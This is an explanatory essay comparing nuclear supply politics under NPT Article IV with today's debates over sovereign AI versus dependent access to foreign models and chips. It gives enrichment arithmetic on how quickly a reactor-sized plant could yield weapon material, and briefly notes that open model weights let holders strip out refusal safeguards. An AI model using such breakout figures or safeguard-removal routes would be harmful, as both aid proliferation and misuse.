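# National capability or dependent access: what recipient states have demanded, from NPT Article IV to sovereign AI

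## What supplier and recipient states disagree about

A few states produce nearly all the world's enriched uranium, the usual fuel of nuclear power stations, and the United States and China dominate advanced AI. Any other state that wants these technologies can buy or be given access by a supplier, or it can try to acquire the means to produce them at home. Governments have argued over this choice for nuclear technology since the 1950s, and they are now arguing over it for AI.

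Sovereign capability means the ability to produce and run a technology at home without another state's continuing consent. Dependent access means using a technology that a foreign supplier, or the supplier's government, can limit or withdraw. Suppliers usually offer access because it costs the recipient less and limits the spread of a technology with military uses. Recipients have often accepted and then asked for more, arguing that a supplier can cut off whatever it provides.

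### From ore to reactor fuel, or to a bomb

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself, and most power reactors need fuel that is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235.

Uranium ore becomes reactor fuel in four steps. A mill crushes the ore, leaches the uranium out with acid and dries it into an oxide called yellowcake. A large reactor of 1,000 megawatts needs about 200 tonnes of yellowcake a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*. A conversion plant then turns the oxide into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. An enrichment plant spins the gas in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, so that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift outward and the gas near the axis becomes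 richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands together. Finally, a fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into solid fuel.

The same centrifuges that enrich uranium to 5 percent for reactor fuel can enrich it to the level weapon designers prefer, above 90 percent. A commercial plant is laid out for reactor fuel, so making weapon material would mean reconnecting its centrifuges or passing the gas through them again.

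Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns out a mass P of product and a mass T of waste, known as tails. If the fractions of uranium-235 in the three are x_F, x_P and x_T, the work is P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]. The physicist John Holdren works through the numbers for a reactor and a bomb, starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the tails (Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, uses a published calculator that gives the same results as the formula):

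| | One year's fuel for a 1,000-megawatt reactor | One implosion weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in the product | 5% | 93% |
| Mass of product | 20,000 kg | 25 kg |
| Work per kilogram | 7.3 SWU | 202 SWU |
| Total work | 146,000 SWU | about 5,000 SWU |

So a plant just big enough to supply one large reactor could instead enrich the uranium for about 29 such weapons a year, or one every twelve or thirteen days. For the cruder gun-type design, which needs perhaps 50 kilograms, it could enrich enough for about 14 a year. Other estimates are similar. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts the reactor's annual need at about 140,000 SWU, and *HALEU Some Safeguards Implications* (2024), from VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna, puts the enrichment work for one weapon at 5,370 SWU.

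A bomb takes relatively little enrichment work because it is small, and because most of the work is done in the early stages, when there is still a lot of uranium-238 to remove. A tonne of natural uranium yields 120–130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel but only 5.6 kilograms of weapon-grade material. Holdren calculates that enriching uranium to 5 percent takes 71 percent of the work needed to reach 93 percent, while VCDNP puts the share at about 84 percent. The figures differ because VCDNP's is consistent with a plant run for speed, which discards tails still containing around 2 percent uranium-235, while Holdren's assumes a plant that processes the reactor fuel until the tails contain only 0.3 percent.

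Specialists use the word latency for how close a state is to a weapon because of technology it holds for permitted uses. Before the American strikes of June 2025, for example, Iran had an enrichment capacity that Holdren puts at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little to fuel its one power reactor, at Bushehr, which needs around 150,000 and runs on Russian fuel, but even the low end would have covered about six gun-type weapons a year on paper. A state that builds toward independence in fuel could therefore arm itself long before it could supply its own reactors, and outsiders can't tell from the size of the plant which of the two it is after. Holdren guesses that Iran wanted several things at once, among them a weapon option and a hedge against Russia cutting off the fuel.

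### The nuclear bargain

Governments considered a way around this problem as early as 1946, when the United States proposed international ownership or management of every facility that could contribute to a weapon. The Soviet Union replied with a plan for national ownership. Neither plan went into effect, but the Soviet idea became the basis of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957 (CSSS JMCNS, *NPT Briefing Book*, 2019). States would own their nuclear plants, and the agency would check what they did with them. The IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it passes suspected violations to the UN Security Council, which can punish them.

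The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, built a bargain on that arrangement. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are IAEA inspections and accounting to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises them help in using it, and the five undertake to pursue disarmament. The text does not mention enrichment. In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026) concludes that the treaty generally permits enrichment under safeguards but does not oblige anyone to sell the technology. Many developing states read the promise of help more broadly and object to the export controls that suppliers have added since. Goodman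 finds little evidence that those controls have infringed anyone's rights, though he spent thirty years in the US State Department and his reading is close to that of the suppliers.

Most states with reactors buy their enrichment abroad. Four companies (Russia's Rosatom, the British-Dutch-German Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano) held nearly all of the world's enrichment capacity in 2022, according to the World Nuclear Association. Some states have bought shares in a foreign plant. At Eurodif in France, co-owners including Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran received a claim on the enriched uranium but no access to the technology.

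### What it means to have an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that represent the strength of the connections in a network loosely inspired by the brain. Developers train the model by feeding the network huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The first stage of training uses the most computation. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second stage, which uses less computation, developers refine the model for particular uses and teach it to refuse harmful requests.

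Running a finished model, called inference, also takes chips, but each answer needs far fewer than training does. Compute means the chips and data centers used for both training and inference. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, puts the US share of the world's AI compute at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent.

Most users never have a copy of the weights. They send questions over the internet to the developer's computers and receive answers on a web page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's model. Some developers instead publish the weights, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models.

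Model weights are comparable to reactor fuel in that whoever holds them starts with the most expensive stage of the work already done. The holder can retrain the model for other purposes at much lower cost, including purposes its developer trained it to refuse. The comparison is limited because no amount of retraining is certain to produce a dangerous capability, whereas enough further enrichment always produces weapon-grade uranium.

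### A ladder from access to capability

"Sharing AI" can therefore mean different things. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes a range from a model that only its makers may know about to one that anyone can download. A state worried about dependence can usefully extend that range to chips and skills, and ask at each point who can still cut off its access.

| What the recipient gets | Who can still switch it off | What is left after a cut-off |
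|---|---|---|
| Outputs, such as a translated textbook or a drug design | The provider, by sending no more | Everything already delivered |
| Metered access through an interface | The developer or its government, at once | Past answers |
| A hosted model, running in a data center on local soil | The supplier, if it operates the system or holds its keys | The building, perhaps the chips |
| Weights | Nobody, for the copy in hand | A working model that slowly falls behind |
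| Chips | Ordinarily nobody, once installed; the supplier's government can stop new deliveries | Hardware, until it wears out |
| The know-how to train | Nobody | Skills that still need chips |

Suppliers keep the most control when they provide metered access. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a developer offering a model through an interface can charge for use and enforce safeguards, and that it gives up both when it releases the weights. The developer's government can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Bove (2026) reported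 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July.

Even access alone can transfer a little capability in AI, whereas burning reactor fuel doesn't teach a state to enrich uranium. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, so a customer with only access can pick up some of what the supplier's model can do.

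Hosting a model on its own territory may give a state less independence than it appears to. Chinese firms such as Zhipu AI sell foreign governments packages of Chinese models and on-site hardware, and CSET judges that the buyers host their systems locally but remain dependent on Chinese technology. Who can shut such a system down depends on whose staff run it, whether the weights are stored on site in readable form, and who supplies the updates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a US-led group of allies jointly train a model, which members could either query centrally or run at sites on their own territory. In an older case of local hosting without full control, the United States regulates Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico but has no access to the technology inside it.

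Once a state has downloaded a model's weights, the supplier can no longer control or recall that copy. A state without large computing resources can adapt a smaller open-weight model to its own needs on ordinary servers, which is why *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats such models as one of the main routes to AI capacity for poorer countries. The same paper concedes that this openness also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

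Chips are harder to classify as national capability or dependent access. A government that owns its chips can run whatever it likes on them, but one that rents them abroad is still a metered customer. On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule to stop restricted users from reaching advanced American chips remotely through data centers in third countries (BIS 2026). Even governments that own their chips might not always control them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips that need a renewable operating license, which would let one group of states disable much of another's compute. The paper also describes the reverse, in which a model is shared onto such chips so that the sharing could not be undone. Both are design ideas rather than features of the chips states now buy.

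People keep their know-how, but they cannot use it to train a model without compute. More generally, a state is only as independent as the least secure input it relies on. If it runs freely available weights on rented foreign chips, nobody can take the weights back, but the foreign supplier can still cut off access to the chips.

### Four answers, and where they part

Access-only benefit-sharing, the form of AI sharing that suppliers find easiest to offer, gives other states the use of AI systems but neither the weights nor the means to build them. Some recipients want what GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* calls technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. Between the two lie most of the positions that governments and their advisers have taken:

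- Own capability. The state should produce and run the technology itself, because dependence is a harm even while supplies keep flowing.
- Guaranteed access. The supplier keeps the technology and backs delivery with a supply assurance, a promise or reserve for use if someone cuts off normal supply for political reasons.
- Capability at home under supplier conditions. The facilities stand on the recipient's soil and run under rules that the supplier state sets or approves.
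- Many suppliers. The state goes on importing, but spreads its purchases so that no single government can stop it.

Much of the disagreement is about how reliable suppliers are. If cut-offs are rare and short, a reserve or a second supplier protects against most of the danger at a small fraction of the cost of a national program. GovAI's report, which is broadly sympathetic to sharing, warns that the leading AI states could renege, which might leave a recipient that had planned around the promised benefits worse off than if it had never received them.

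Recipients' motives matter as much but are harder to observe. A fuel guarantee should satisfy a government that wants electricity, but it offers little to one that wants prestige or the option to build a weapon. Iran's likely motives suggest that a government can want all three at once.

National capability may also bring less independence in AI than in nuclear enrichment. A determined middle-sized state can enrich uranium, and Brazil produces modest quantities with its own centrifuges. In AI, a "national" model may run on American chips in a foreign company's cloud. CSET argues that nearly every country will end up with partial sovereignty, controlling some layers of the technology and depending on foreign suppliers for others. If that is right, the case for national capability depends on what a state gains by controlling particular layers.

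Safety divides the four views most sharply, because a supplier may have grounds to refuse even a friendly state. An enrichment plant reduces the time needed to build a bomb, whatever its owner intends today, and published model weights are available to people no government has vetted. Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarizing the GovAI report, write that sharing the resources to develop AI best serves self-determination but also raises the most concern about spreading powerful dual-use technology. The recipients who most want independence are asking for what suppliers are least willing to share.

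## What Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises

States that claim a right to enrich uranium usually base the claim on Article IV of the NPT. The article has two paragraphs, one on what a state may do for itself and one on what states owe each other. Governments have disagreed about both, mostly over enrichment, since they negotiated the treaty in the 1960s.

### The wording

Paragraph 1 of Article IV, as reprinted in the International Peace Institute's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of the parties to peaceful nuclear energy. Lawyers call this a savings clause, because it leaves an existing right unaffected by the rest of the treaty and does not create a new one. The right covers "research, production and use". The word "production" most helps a state that wants to enrich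 uranium, though the sentence refers to producing nuclear energy, not fuel.

All parties hold the Article IV right "without discrimination", so a state that already enriches uranium appears to have no greater right than one that does not. They must also exercise it "in conformity with Articles I and II". Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to help anyone else get a nuclear weapon, and Article II forbids all other parties to make one, acquire one or seek help in making one. A state that enriches uranium for a bomb therefore can't invoke Article IV. It is harder to say whether the article protects a state that enriches for fuel and could make a bomb later. Article IV does not list Article III, which requires safeguards, among its conditions.

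Under paragraph 2, all parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and have the right to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also "co-operate in contributing" to peaceful uses of nuclear energy elsewhere, with "due consideration" for the needs of developing areas. The drafters did not specify how much exchange is possible or who decides.

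### What recipient states asked for

Much of this vagueness came from bargaining. The fullest account is *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* by Shaker (1980), who was in Egypt's delegation to the disarmament committee in Geneva during the negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union, which co-chaired the committee, presented identical drafts in August 1967. These gave the parties a right to exchange information and to contribute to peaceful uses, but obliged nobody to supply anything. Other states then tried to turn the right into a duty.

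| State | What it proposed | What the treaty contains |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | A "duty to contribute" to other states' nuclear development, according to ability | A promise to "co-operate in contributing" |
| Nigeria | An undertaking to facilitate exchange, in place of a bare right to take part | Both the undertaking and the right |
| Italy | Supply of nuclear materials and equipment | The words "equipment" and "materials", with no guarantee of supply |
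| Chile | Attention to countries less advanced in the nuclear field | "Due consideration" for developing areas |
| Romania | Rights "on a basis of equality" | Only "without discrimination", which Canada said meant the same |
| Brazil | A right to make nuclear explosives for civil uses | A ban on making them, and a promise in Article V to share any benefits |

Mexico's proposal went furthest. Its delegate wanted a true legal obligation, but admitted that it would be imperfect because it ultimately depended on the will of the nuclear powers. Canada worried that a "duty" might mean meeting every request. Britain objected that some countries would expect to get for nothing what others had worked hard to produce, and the United States found the wording too sweeping. Shaker notes that the compromise is weaker than even a plain obligation to contribute.

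Italy worried most about being cut off from nuclear supplies. It had little coal or oil and remembered struggling to get German coal during the Second World War. Its delegate argued that states giving up nuclear weapons had to be able to rely on supplies of nuclear material at all times. The foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had already proposed that the nuclear-weapon states transfer some of their fissile material to the others at a reduced price. Delegates praised the idea but never seriously examined it. Italy did secure a statement in the UN resolution commending the treaty that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear materials and the equipment to process them, but that statement is not in the treaty itself.

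In September 1968, two months after the treaty opened for signature, a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states discussed enrichment directly. Spain complained that keeping the technology secret went against the spirit of Article IV, and Switzerland asked for access to it. The conference only invited the nuclear powers to tell the IAEA from time to time what they might declassify. Egypt's delegate warned against turning developing countries into a market for finished nuclear products, dependent on the advanced states much as semi-colonial economies had been.

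### A right to the whole fuel cycle

Iran reads Article IV most broadly. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* (Pandey, 2026) quotes a March 2026 working paper in which Iran claims a right to all peaceful nuclear technology, "including enrichment and reprocessing", free of any condition. (Reprocessing extracts plutonium, the other main bomb material, from used fuel.) The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, more cautiously asserts in its own paper a sovereign right to set fuel-cycle policy in accordance with each state's "rights and obligations under the Treaty".

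The legal scholar Daniel Joyner made a fuller case for the recipients in a 2011 book. He treats the treaty as a contract. The superpowers' early drafts dealt only with non-proliferation, and the other states would not have accepted the treaty without the articles on peaceful use and disarmament. He argues that those articles carry the same legal weight as the ban on new nuclear arsenals, and that suppliers break the contract when, for example, they sell only to customers who agree not to enrich uranium.

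Norman Wulf, who led the US delegation to the 2000 review conference, answered Joyner in Arms Control Today's *Misinterpreting the NPT*. He contrasts the outright prohibitions of Articles I and II with the looser wording of Article IV, such as "facilitate" and "fullest possible." He also denies that non-nuclear states joined as a favor to the nuclear powers, since they gained a binding promise that their neighbors would not acquire nuclear weapons. And suppliers have always attached conditions to their sales. American law imposed such conditions before the treaty existed, and the parties knew of the practice when they made the treaty permanent in 1995.

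Wulf seems to have the stronger argument about exports. Mexico asked for a duty to share and did not get one, so it is hard to argue that the text contains one. But none of his points is an argument against a state building its own centrifuges.

### A freedom without a claim on suppliers

Goodman argues in the Arms Control Association's journal that the useful questions are what the treaty requires, permits and prohibits. On that basis, he concludes that the treaty permits safeguarded enrichment, although no clause grants a right to it.

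The best evidence that the treaty does not prohibit civil enrichment comes from William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, who told the Senate in 1968 that enrichment for a peaceful program would not violate Article II "so long as these activities were safeguarded". Switzerland had earlier told the committee's co-chairmen that it did not count civil enrichment as "manufacture" of a weapon. The drafting history also supports this reading. A 1965 Soviet draft would have barred non-nuclear states even from preparing to manufacture weapons, which might have covered enrichment, but the final text leaves those words out.

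It is less clear how much weight Foster's testimony deserves. Goodman treats it as authoritative because the United States co-wrote the treaty. The physicist James Acton, who publicized the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), thought Foster was extremely clear but that one paragraph of testimony hardly settles a question of international law.

American officials were just as clear that they had not promised exports. The US Atomic Energy Commission told the Senate that Article IV would not oblige the United States to meet every request and left it free to decide case by case. The US position on enrichment itself has since become less favorable. Foster had told senators that safeguarded enrichment was no violation, but Ford (2005), in *NPT Article IV*, a State Department statement to that year's review conference, called the treaty "silent" on whether even states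 that comply with it have a right to the full fuel cycle.

### A right that stops where inspection fails

Some American analysts want to draw the line earlier. Robert Zarate, in a chapter of Sokolski's *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010), argues that Article IV protects a nuclear activity only if it passes three tests. The activity must bring an economic benefit, because the preamble speaks of sharing "benefits". It must carry a low risk of proliferation, because of Articles I and II. And the IAEA must be able to safeguard it effectively, because Article III requires safeguards to verify the other promises.

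Zarate's model is Article V. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosives, but the same explosives could be used as bombs. The treaty therefore kept them from states without nuclear weapons and promised those states the benefits of peaceful explosions instead. Zarate would treat enrichment the same way, so a state could go without an enrichment plant as long as it received the fuel.

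Henry Sokolski, the volume's editor, adds the practical argument that the IAEA loses count of many bombs' worth of material each year at declared fuel-making plants, and that inspectors in a hostile country could not detect a diversion early enough for anyone to stop it. Holdren's figure supports him on timing, since it implies that a plant sized to fuel one reactor could make enough material for a bomb in under two weeks.

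This argument would justify a stricter treaty than the one the drafters wrote. They banned nuclear explosives by name and wrote a separate article to compensate the states that agreed to forgo them. They did neither for enrichment, although delegates had raised the issue. Zarate himself quotes Alva Myrdal of Sweden, who described bomb-making as a ladder with many rungs and asked on which rung to place the ban, and a Burmese delegate who replied that the important dividing line was the production of fissile material. The negotiators did not adopt that line. Sokolski concedes that most foreign ministries, including Washington's, accept a broader right than he does, and countries such as Germany and the Netherlands have enriched uranium under safeguards for decades.

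A narrower argument holds up better, namely that a state cannot break its safeguards agreement and keep the full protection of Article IV. In 2000 the review conference described the right as one that parties exercise in conformity with "articles I, II and III", and a Non-Aligned summit repeated the phrase in 2006. The meaning of Foster's word "safeguarded" is also open to dispute. Most enrichment plants qualify if it means only that inspectors visit, but perhaps few do if it means that inspectors could raise the alarm in time. Foster said that placing an activity under safeguards would not by itself prove that it complied with the treaty.

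Goodman's reading fits the text and the record best, and it is awkward for recipients. The treaty supports a state that can develop enrichment by itself, under safeguards and for peaceful ends, but a state that needs to buy the technology still depends on the goodwill of suppliers.

### How suppliers narrowed the right

Suppliers have used that discretion mainly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its members agree on common export guidelines, which are stricter for enrichment and reprocessing than for reactors. The treaty requires safeguards only on the exported items. Since 1992 the group has generally required a buyer to have safeguards on all its nuclear material, though it later waived this requirement for India, which never joined the NPT. Spring (2006), in *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*,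 warned the US Congress that full cooperation with India could turn a qualified right into an innate one.

Shaker thought the group's aims were legitimate but objected that its members had drawn up the first guidelines in secret, without the developing countries, and in a spirit of denial. In 1979 a Non-Aligned summit in Havana condemned the suppliers' "monopolistic policies". But the group always included non-nuclear-weapon states. Wulf counted 41 of them among its members and only five nuclear-weapon states.

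In February 2004 President George W. Bush went much further, proposing that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. States that renounced both technologies would get reliable access to fuel. Ford defended the plan by pointing out that more than 170 parties had already decided they did not need such plants. But many states with no plans to enrich still wanted to keep the option. According to Sokolski, the states unwilling to give up the right included Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina. The plan would also have treated states differently according to what they had already built, which is hard to reconcile with Article IV's phrase "without discrimination".

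In 2011, the suppliers finally agreed on criteria based mostly on a buyer's conduct. A buyer of enrichment technology must be an NPT party in good standing and must accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, or, for the time being, a regional inspection system that the agency has approved. Suppliers should also avoid, as far as practicable, sharing the knowledge needed to copy the plant, so even a buyer that meets every condition may be able to run its plant without being able to build another.

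Recipient states have also won some wording in their favor. In 1978 a special session of the UN General Assembly declared that others should respect each country's choices in peaceful nuclear energy without jeopardizing its fuel-cycle policies, and the 2010 review conference adopted similar wording. Iran relies on these texts, but they give it limited help because respecting a country's decision to enrich does not require selling it centrifuges. Wulf also argues that review-conference documents are political commitments and not law, which weakens Iran's use of the 2010 text as much as Zarate's use of the 2000 text.

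### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties met again in New York in April and May 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran for the second time in less than a year. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so.

The president of the 2026 Review Conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to find a text everyone could accept. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that he called one paragraph a very important reason for the impasse. That paragraph expressed concern about breaches of safeguards agreements and added that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *One Day To Go* that an earlier draft had referred to a diplomatic solution. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States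 insisted on naming Iran, while Iran refused to accept this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

Viet never put the text to a decision, so no state formally blocked it. But the American delegate accused Iran of holding the other parties "hostage", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks other disputes could also have prevented agreement on the draft, which no longer included its paragraphs on North Korea and on the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries.

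The disputed paragraph was about Iran's compliance with Articles II and III, not what Article IV allows. At the conference, Iran did call any measure meant to hamper the Article IV right a material breach of the treaty, and it asked the conference to declare that proliferation concerns could never restrict the right (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, 2026). But the draft's passages on peaceful uses were among its more popular parts, and most states praised them in the second week, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. Even an agreed document would probably not have settled the meaning of Article IV. Goodman had written in March that the only text on this subject that can win consensus is one that repeats the treaty's words without elaboration.

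## The case that dependence is itself the harm

Recipients of nuclear technology have complained since the 1960s about depending on the goodwill of suppliers, and importers of AI now make much the same complaint. The complaint usually combines three arguments that call for different remedies.

The argument from risk is that supply may stop. A government that runs its hospitals or tax offices on imported AI could lose the service in a trade dispute, and heavier use would make that loss worse.

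The economic argument is that dependence is a bad deal even if supply never stops, because profits, data and the most skilled work go abroad. Local engineers learn to operate the technology but not to make it, so the country has to keep buying it.

The argument from power is that a supplier able to stop deliveries has power over the recipient even if it never stops them. If so, dependence is a harm even while supply is uninterrupted and the price is fair.

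If deliveries were certain to continue forever, the argument from risk would no longer apply. The supplier could answer the argument from cost with lower prices, a share of the profits and training for foreign engineers. But improvements like these would not answer the argument from power, which is about who decides rather than what the recipient gets.

### Freedom under a kindly master

The fullest version of the argument from power comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. Its best-known living proponent is Philip Pettit. Republicans define freedom as non-domination, or not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power, whereas on the more familiar view people are free as long as nobody interferes with them.

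The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains the difference with the example of a slave whose well-meaning master mostly leaves him alone. Most people find it absurd to call this slave fairly free, or to say that he becomes freer as he learns to read his master's moods and stay in favor, yet both follow if freedom is non-interference. By that definition, a colony is also fairly free if its imperial ruler rarely governs it. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that a power able to make the American colonies pay one penny could make them pay their last.

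Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, extends the idea to whole peoples. A stronger state, a multinational company or an international agency dominates a people if it can, at its own discretion, remove or penalize that people's options or deceive them about those options. Pettit suggests a "straight-talk test", which countries pass if their representatives can deal frankly with one another and none has to speak like a supplicant. A government that softened its criticism of the United States because its ministries ran on American models would fail the test, even if no American official had ever threatened it.

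Some philosophers reply that non-domination is just an obscure name for being securely free from interference. If they are right, the argument from power reduces to the argument from risk, and a reliable enough supply would meet both objections. Pettit responds that the source of the security matters. People are still dominated if they depend on a master who is certain to stay kind, and the republican remedy is to reduce either the master's power or their dependency.

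A state can reduce its dependency by building its own capability, finding more suppliers, or reducing the supplier's power. On one republican definition, power stops being arbitrary when effective and publicly known rules control it, and on another when the people subject to it control it. A supplier therefore still dominates the recipient if deliveries are certain only because the supplier is well disposed. Much of the domination is gone if the supplier has lost the ability to refuse, for example because the fuel is already in a store it does not control. So the argument from power rules out relying on a supplier's good character, but it does not by itself show that a state needs its own plant.

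Pettit also limits a people's "sovereign liberties" to choices that all peoples could exercise together without harming one another. Generating nuclear electricity seems to qualify. Enrichment is more doubtful. It can free one state from domination while exposing another to it, because a country whose neighbor could soon make a bomb may also have to be careful what it says.

### What "digital colonialism" means

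In 1968 Egypt's delegate compared nuclear importers to semi-colonial economies. Since the late 2010s a group of scholars has applied the comparison to digital technology, mostly by developing the argument from cost. Activists in the Global South have also helped develop the critique, as Nothias (2025) shows in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*.

Couldry and Mejias (2018) argue in *Data Colonialism* that companies have to produce data before they can appropriate it, because data, unlike the oil it is often compared to, isn't found in nature. Companies do this by arranging daily life so that it generates data, for instance by moving conversations and payments onto their platforms. In *Today's colonial "data grab" is deepening global inequalities* (2024), Couldry and Mejias compare this to the colonial seizure of land.

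Kwet's *Digital colonialism* defines the term more broadly, as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation politically, economically and socially. Kwet mainly blames American companies, which own most of the software, cloud services and platforms that the rest of the world uses. The essay draws parallels between old and new colonialism feature by feature, though each parallel has its limits.

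| Classic colonialism | Digital counterpart in Kwet's account | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing land and minerals | Collecting data about people's lives | The owner of seized land loses it; a person whose data a company copies still has the data |
| Ports and railways | Undersea cables and cloud data centers | The host government can tax, regulate or ban the company |
| Exploited labor | Cobalt miners, data labelers and content moderators | Most work for wages, though very low ones |
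| Shipping out raw materials and selling back manufactures | Shipping out data and selling back AI services | Many of the services are free to the user |
| Military conquest and foreign rule | Dependence on companies with ties to the US government | No foreign governor makes the law |

Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, accepts some of these differences. Corporations rather than governments drive the new form of colonization, and they do it without brute force. But the effect on local industry may be similar. Birhane cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90 percent of its software, which leaves local programmers making add-ons for foreign packages. Birhane also cites Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was mapping the population of most of Africa, a job that Birhane says the company assigned to itself. Birhane does not reject AI, or even Western AI, and praises a model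 that a Kenyan researcher's team built to diagnose disease in cassava plants.

Scholars who accept the comparison disagree about how literally to take it. The geographers who proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2016 meant it as a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The Decolonial Turn in Data and Technology Research*, argue that colonial extraction is still a real feature of capitalism. Halpern agrees that colonial patterns persist but cautions against broad analogies that obscure the differences between empires. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* warns that talk of empire produces polemic instead of analysis.

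The comparison is weakest on violence. Colonial powers killed people and took their land, and nothing a cloud company does is equivalent. It is stronger on the pattern of trade, in which poorer countries provide cheap inputs and buy back expensive products. The workers who label data and rank a model's answers are a clear example. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contractor Scale AI paid $21.55 an hour for this work in German and $1.43 in Telugu, a major Indian language. Scale has also shut whole countries out of its platform overnight without explanation, so workers as well as customers can be cut off.

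These writers think free access can make dependence worse. Kwet describes Microsoft training teachers in South Africa and supplying tablets and software to a university there. Students who grow up with one company's products tend to keep using them, and some become programmers who build on them. Kwet also argues that cloud services undid much of the independence that free software had given users, because the programs run on the provider's computers. By this reasoning, a rich country that offered poor ones unlimited free use of its AI systems would be recruiting customers and collecting their data.

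### How governments make the case

Governments seldom go as far as the scholars, but South Korea comes close. According to the London research institute Chatham House, the country announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and its lead strategist called for control of every layer of the technology and freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the US–China race. One Korean grievance was that a foreign company had decided how to describe Korean territory, in a service that was working normally. Yew and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4's answers presented the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which contradicts the Korean government's position and encouraged efforts to build Korean models.

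One weakness in that complaint is that the model's answer was accurate, since Japan does claim the islands. A government that wants a model to repeat its own view may be seeking power over its citizens as much as independence from a supplier.

European governments and Canada worry more about foreign laws and losing access. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Chatham House reports that a Canadian government paper warned in November 2025 that the country's data sovereignty would be in danger if another jurisdiction claimed such control and acted on it. After Washington restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) declared that the "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical and urged Europe to develop its own frontier models. These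 arguments concern risks that a sufficiently trustworthy supplier could in principle remove.

Governments in the Global South more often pursue independence together with development. Indonesia's strategy calls for avoiding foreign dependencies and gives priority to public services. A partnership there has produced open models in local languages with Nvidia's help. The African Union's declaration on AI includes sovereign computing infrastructure. India has committed about $1.14 billion to a program of public computing power and models in Indian languages.

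Few of these governments expect to make everything themselves. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and calls self-sufficiency impossible for most countries. Belli works at a law school in Rio de Janeiro, and this view is common among scholars in the Global South.

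### If every state depends on others

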